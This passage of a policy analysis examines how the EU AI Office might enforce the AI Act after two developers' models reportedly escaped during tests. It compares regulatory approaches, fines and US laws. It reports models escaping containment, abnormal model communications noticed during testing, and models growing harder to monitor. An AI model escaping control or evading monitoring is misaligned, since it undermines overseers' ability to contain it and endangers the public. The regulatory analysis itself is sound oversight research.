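The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received them. According to a news report relayed in Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), questions on copyright went to more than 30 companies, while questions on security went to selected developers of the most advanced models. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, explained that officials had already been in close dialogue with some of the others.

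Responsive regulation recommends this kind of restraint with companies that are already talking to the regulator. But the Commission did not name the companies it questioned (The Star, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, 2026), so a developer that had to answer a long questionnaire can't easily check whether the Commission had good reason to spare its rivals. The developer could therefore suspect favouritism even if there was none.

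In October the Commission demanded more information from the two developers whose models had escaped, as dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on the 9th. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

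The next step would be a formal investigation. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic and could begin that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson's reply that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers.

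So far, the AI Office has escalated roughly as the theory recommends. It accepted voluntary reports, decided they were inadequate, and demanded more information within three months of the first disclosure. The inspector at Pike River, by contrast, was still waiting for a proper second exit seven months after he first asked for one. But the Commission has only asked questions, not imposed a sanction, and no public evidence shows whether its actions have led either developer to run safer tests.

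### Whether the Act covers a model under test

The models escaped during tests, and the Act may not apply to testing. According to a legal commentary, Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market, and the Act defines a provider as someone who places a model on the market. A developer that never intended to release a model can therefore argue that the duties to assess risks and report serious incidents never began.

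People familiar with the planned investigations told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Lawyers had questioned this interpretation in October. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the two cases as a test of how far the EU AI Act applies.

If the lawyers are right that a careless test breaches no rule, the expected fine for one is zero however high the maximum is, so fines cannot deter it. Dialogue can still help, because an official can ask a developer to seal its test environment without citing a breach, but the developer can refuse without penalty.

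The Commission could instead fine the companies on the broader reading and let the courts settle the law. But the developers might react as mining managers did after Gretley, when almost all of them resented convictions for harm that nobody had intended. The developers had also been open about the incidents. If other companies conclude that they can avoid a fine by not reporting an escape, the AI Office will learn less about future escapes. It could reduce this risk by announcing in advance that it will treat companies that report promptly and fully more leniently than those that conceal incidents.

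### Procedural safeguards and the industry's complaints

In July 2026, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) set out how the Commission would test models and conduct cases that could lead to fines. Its rules cover several facets of procedural justice. A developer receives the Commission's preliminary findings and can answer them in writing, which gives it voice. The developer can also see the documents behind the findings, which helps it correct mistakes. Outside experts who test models must declare any interests and have no ties to AI providers that compromise their independence.

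The European arm of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA Europe), which represents technology companies, had objected to the draft. It asked the Commission to strengthen "procedural fairness and rights of defence" (CCIA Europe, 2026). The table compares some of its complaints with the final text.

| Complaint about the draft | Final regulation |
|---|---|
| 14 days is too short to answer preliminary findings; developers need at least four weeks, or up to two months in complex cases | At least 21 days |
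| The 50-page limit on answers needs exceptions | Still 50 pages, not counting annexes of evidence |
| The Commission could order urgent interim measures without hearing the developer | Kept, with no provision for a hearing first |
| Officials could demand every kind of access that employees have | Kept, where appropriate to the aims of the test |
| Officials could make a developer switch off its logs of their access | Kept, as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the test require |
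| Developers could not formally object to an outside expert | Developers can submit reasoned concerns about an expert |
| The Commission could reopen a closed case at any time | Grounds listed, such as misleading information or broken commitments, but the list is open-ended |

The Commission changed its position on the deadline and the experts but kept nearly all of its powers. Other respondents may have asked for the same changes, so CCIA Europe's comments may not have caused them. But in the Vietnamese trial, consultation affected firms even when their own comments had changed nothing.

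Some of these complaints conflict with effective inspection. A developer that logs every question officials ask a model could learn what they are looking for, much as advance notice helped managers at the Baryulgil asbestos mine hide breaches. CCIA Europe's worry is also reasonable, because logs help to detect intruders and the Act requires good cybersecurity. The association suggested a controlled test environment that keeps the logs while protecting the officials' secrecy, which might satisfy both sides.

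A developer accused of a breach wants access to the whole file, but a rival that supplied some of the evidence wants its trade secrets kept confidential. The Commission compromises by showing unredacted documents only to named outside lawyers and experts, who can't pass them on to the accused company. An accused developer may find this unfair, though it might think the same access too generous if its own secrets were in the file.

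Interim measures, which can include keeping a model off the market, are harder to reconcile with giving developers a say. The Commission can order them before opening a case if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the evidence suggests a breach. CCIA Europe wanted the Commission to drop this power, or at least to hear the developer and show a "direct and immediate" risk. Waiting for a hearing could make the order too late to prevent the damage. But the Commission could act first, hear the developer within days, and lift the order if it was a mistake.

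A lobbying group made these complaints about a text that nobody had yet applied. AI developers themselves may hold milder views, as large Australian businesses did.

### Which conditions for cooperation hold

The best evidence for voice comes from face-to-face meetings in Australian nursing homes and Vietnamese firms. The AI Office can meet developers this way because it oversees only dozens of companies. However, a developer may send its lawyers to the meetings while its engineers decide how to contain a model. In the Dutch tax study, good relations went with smaller corrections only for the tax that senior managers handled themselves. Officials who want safer tests may therefore need to meet the people who run them.

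Officials will find it much harder to observe what developers do. Training and testing take place on a company's own computers, and the public learned of the summer's incidents when the companies disclosed them. Uuk describes an open letter to EU leaders whose signatories include campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and the AI researcher Stuart Russell. They complain that the most demanding obligations depend on what developers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results.

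Companies may leave the most important facts out of their self-reports. According to Huxiu, safety experts found that OpenAI's staff had noticed abnormal communications by its models during tests in May and let training continue, about two months before the company disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. If so, a regulator with its own access might have seen the warning in time. The 737 MAX case shows the danger of letting a manufacturer decide what its regulator needs to know. Australia's "justified trust" approach to tax offers an alternative, because it requires companies to supply independent tests of their controls.

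The AI Office has limited capacity to check for itself. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began, according to Stan. Virkkunen told the European Parliament that the whole office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them working on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández. The office had about one evaluator for each company that received a request, a far better ratio than New Zealand's mine inspectorate had at the time of Pike River. But finding out what a model can do may take an evaluator weeks and a lot of computing power, while a mine inspector can see a missing exit. In *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*, Virkkunen announced a plan to expand the EU's model-testing capacity by 2027.

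Developers and the AI Office will deal with each other for as long as the developers sell in Europe, so each side can reward or punish the other's past conduct. Developers also face more outside scrutiny than firms in many industries. The AI Office has a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, a secure channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build products on a developer's models. Employees are especially useful because they see tests that officials don't. This is not tripartism, however, because the groups behind the open letter have no formal part in enforcement and can only urge the Commission to use its powers.

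### What an early release is worth

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). For a developer with annual revenue of $50 billion, 3% is $1.5 billion, or about 11 days' revenue. The Act uses the previous year's turnover, so if the developer's revenue had doubled since then, the maximum would be $750 million.

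Suppose this developer could release a new model early by skipping a safety evaluation. The table shows how early the release must be for the gain to exceed the fine. The calculations use the full $1.5 billion and count half of the extra revenue as profit. The last column applies the expected-cost formula with a 25% chance of paying the maximum.

| Rise in revenue from the new model | Extra profit per month | Head start that outweighs a certain fine | Head start that outweighs a 25% chance of the fine |
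|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $104 million | 14 months | 3.6 months |
| 20% | $417 million | 3.6 months | 27 days |
| 50% | $1.04 billion | 1.4 months | 11 days |

If a fine were certain, it would outweigh the gain from a one-month head start in all three cases. A 25% chance of the same fine would not outweigh that gain if the model raised revenue by 20% or more. The calculation leaves out reputation and lawsuits, which would make the developer more careful, and any lasting advantage from reaching customers first, which would make it less careful. Judging by the American paper mills, developers might also take one actual fine more seriously than any calculation based on the penalties set in law.

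Losing the European market could cost the developer more than a fine. If Europe supplied a fifth of its revenue, each month out of that market would cost it $833 million in sales. But other companies build their products on these models, and CCIA Europe warned that interim measures could disrupt those companies too. A developer might therefore doubt that the Commission would withdraw a popular model over a late document, just as Australian television stations doubted that they would lose their licences. Threats of intermediate steps, such as ordering a specific safety measure or delaying a single release, are more credible.

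### Haste and irreversible harm

Competition can weaken the incentive to cooperate even when sanctions are credible. Cooperation in Scholz's game requires a company to give the future a weight of at least two-thirds, and an ordinary company's weight is about 0.8 a year. If a developer thinks there is a 30% chance that the AI race will end within a year, after which its dealings with the regulator would no longer matter, its weight falls to 0.8 × 0.7, or 0.56, which is below the threshold. A developer that would cooperate in a calmer market might then prefer to evade.

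The AI Office can offset some of this by reacting faster. If each round of the game lasts three months instead of a year, the same developer gives the next round a weight of about 0.87, well above the threshold. But slow procedure would undo this benefit. A developer has at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings, the Commission can take much longer over the rest of a case, and the developer may release a more capable model in the meantime.

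Regulators also have a reason to act quickly, which is the harm that could occur. The enforcement pyramid assumes that officials can learn from a first failure and respond to it. That assumption is reasonable for a loose handrail but not for an AI system that might help someone start an epidemic. Delay can be expensive even when the chance of harm is small. If a fault has a 1 in 1,000 chance each month of causing $500 billion in damage, each month spent on discussion before it is fixed costs society an average of $500 million.

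The AI Office could follow Baldwin and Black's advice and start near the top of the pyramid for a few dangers, such as a developer releasing a model without testing whether it can help build biological weapons. It could use dialogue for the rest. It could also block a release without accusing anyone of bad faith, much as an inspector stops work in a gassy mine before finding out who is to blame. Developers would probably accept a block more readily if they knew in advance the conditions for lifting it.

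### American laws and bills

The United States relies more on publication and penalties. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. Most of its duties began in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties and, after amendments, is due to take effect in January 2027.

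Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill on 24 September 2026 to create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026). The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the new Congress begins in January 2027, though the senators could reintroduce it. The table compares the maximum penalties for a developer with $50 billion in revenue.

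| Law or bill | Maximum penalty | Time the developer takes to earn that much |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 3% of annual turnover | 11 days |
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 10 minutes |
| RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 10 minutes, then half an hour |
| Schatz–Warner bill | $250,000 per violation per day | 3 minutes for each day of violation |

On the deterrence view, the state penalties are far too small to matter by themselves. A developer may still comply because it fears bad publicity or a lawsuit, or because compliance is cheap. Publishing a document costs little compared with delaying a model, so even a small fine might be enough to get a developer to publish.

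The more serious weakness is that SB 53 lets developers decide much of what goes into their frameworks. Like the American nursing home with the trivial care goals, a developer could promise only what it already does and then keep that promise. Publishing the frameworks helps because outsiders can compare different companies' promises, but they still can't see whether the companies keep them.

State laws may eventually deal with untested models better than the EU does. Huxiu notes that SB 53 counts the computing power used in further training, and that Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act explicitly covers development. But the main disclosure duties depend on deployment, so the laws cover earlier stages mostly through risk assessments of internal use and annual outside audits.

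In September 2026, OpenAI reversed its position and called for strict, binding national safety rules, according to Euronews' *OpenAI cambia rotta e chiede rigide norme nazionali sulla sicurezza dell'IA* (2026). A large developer may want such rules to avoid a different law in each state, but it also has reason to want its competitors held to the same standard. The second motive would lead it to support a regulator that enforces the rules evenly, and to resent and oppose one that doesn't.

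### Other ways to supervise developers

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, favours resident examiners, government officials who would work inside AI developers. American regulators already station staff in large banks and nuclear power plants. Examiners could watch tests and talk to the engineers running them, which would solve much of the AI Office's difficulty in observing conduct. A few examiners at each of ten developers would be affordable. But daily contact with the same people could lead to capture, especially if examiners hoped for a job at a company that pays far more than the government. Rotating examiners between developers and having a separate team review their decisions would help, though they would know less about each company.

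The legal scholar Peter Wills argues for discretionary supervision, in which officials would have wide access to information and would judge each developer's practices case by case, instead of only checking them against fixed rules. Officials could then respond to a danger that lawmakers had not foreseen, such as a model escaping from a test. But it would be hard for them to judge consistently. Dutch food inspectors couldn't agree on how to respond to identical facts, and AI supervisors would have far fewer precedents to guide them. Published reasons and a right of appeal would make their discretion easier to accept, though supervisors might have to withhold some reasons for security.

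Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, would give much of the work of regulating AI developers to private organisations. Government would authorise and oversee bodies that set standards and certify developers that chose to join. In return, those developers would gain protection from some lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Private bodies could pay enough to hire experts and update their standards quickly. Developers that helped shape the standards might also see them as legitimate.

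But a body that depends on developers for its income has a reason to please them. If several compete for clients, a developer could choose the most lenient. Boeing's employees had a similar conflict of interest when they helped to certify the 737 MAX. Ball would reply that government could withdraw a careless body's authority, but officials would need their own access to developers to know when to do it. The protection from lawsuits would also remove one of developers' current reasons to be careful.

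Supporters of penalty-led laws can point to the fall in pollution after fines at American paper mills, and to Pike River and other mines where friendly inspectors failed. A published scale of penalties treats developers equally and reduces the risk of regulatory capture. But fines work best when violations are easy to detect. The paper mills measured their discharges every month, whereas there is no agreed monthly measure of how dangerous an AI model is. Heavy penalties could also lead a developer to hide a model's escape if the escape had a good chance of staying secret.

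These proposals can be combined. Resident examiners could supply the information that makes a fine likely, and private auditors could do routine checks while officials repeat some of them without warning. But the proposals rest on different assumptions about developers. Ball's scheme requires companies to value certification and officials to catch careless certifiers, while a pure penalty law requires only that companies want to avoid fines and expect violations to be caught.

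### The lack of research on developers' views

No published study appears to have examined whether frontier AI developers comply better when they think a regulator is fair. Enforcement in Europe is only a few months old, so there has been little time for one. The evidence consists of lobbying documents, remarks by people who work for providers, and press reports of what companies and officials said. None of it can show whether a developer that felt fairly treated contained its models better.

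An ordinary survey would not settle whether perceived fairness affects developers' compliance, even after several years, because there are so few developers. With 15, a correlation would have to exceed about .51 to be statistically significant, which is much higher than most of the correlations found in other industries. The AI Office could learn more by varying its own procedures. For example, it could randomly choose which technical questions to discuss with a developer's engineers before sending the questions in writing, then use independent tests to check how complete and accurate the answers were. Each developer would answer dozens of questions of both kinds, so researchers could compare the two sets of answers from the same developer instead of comparing very different companies.
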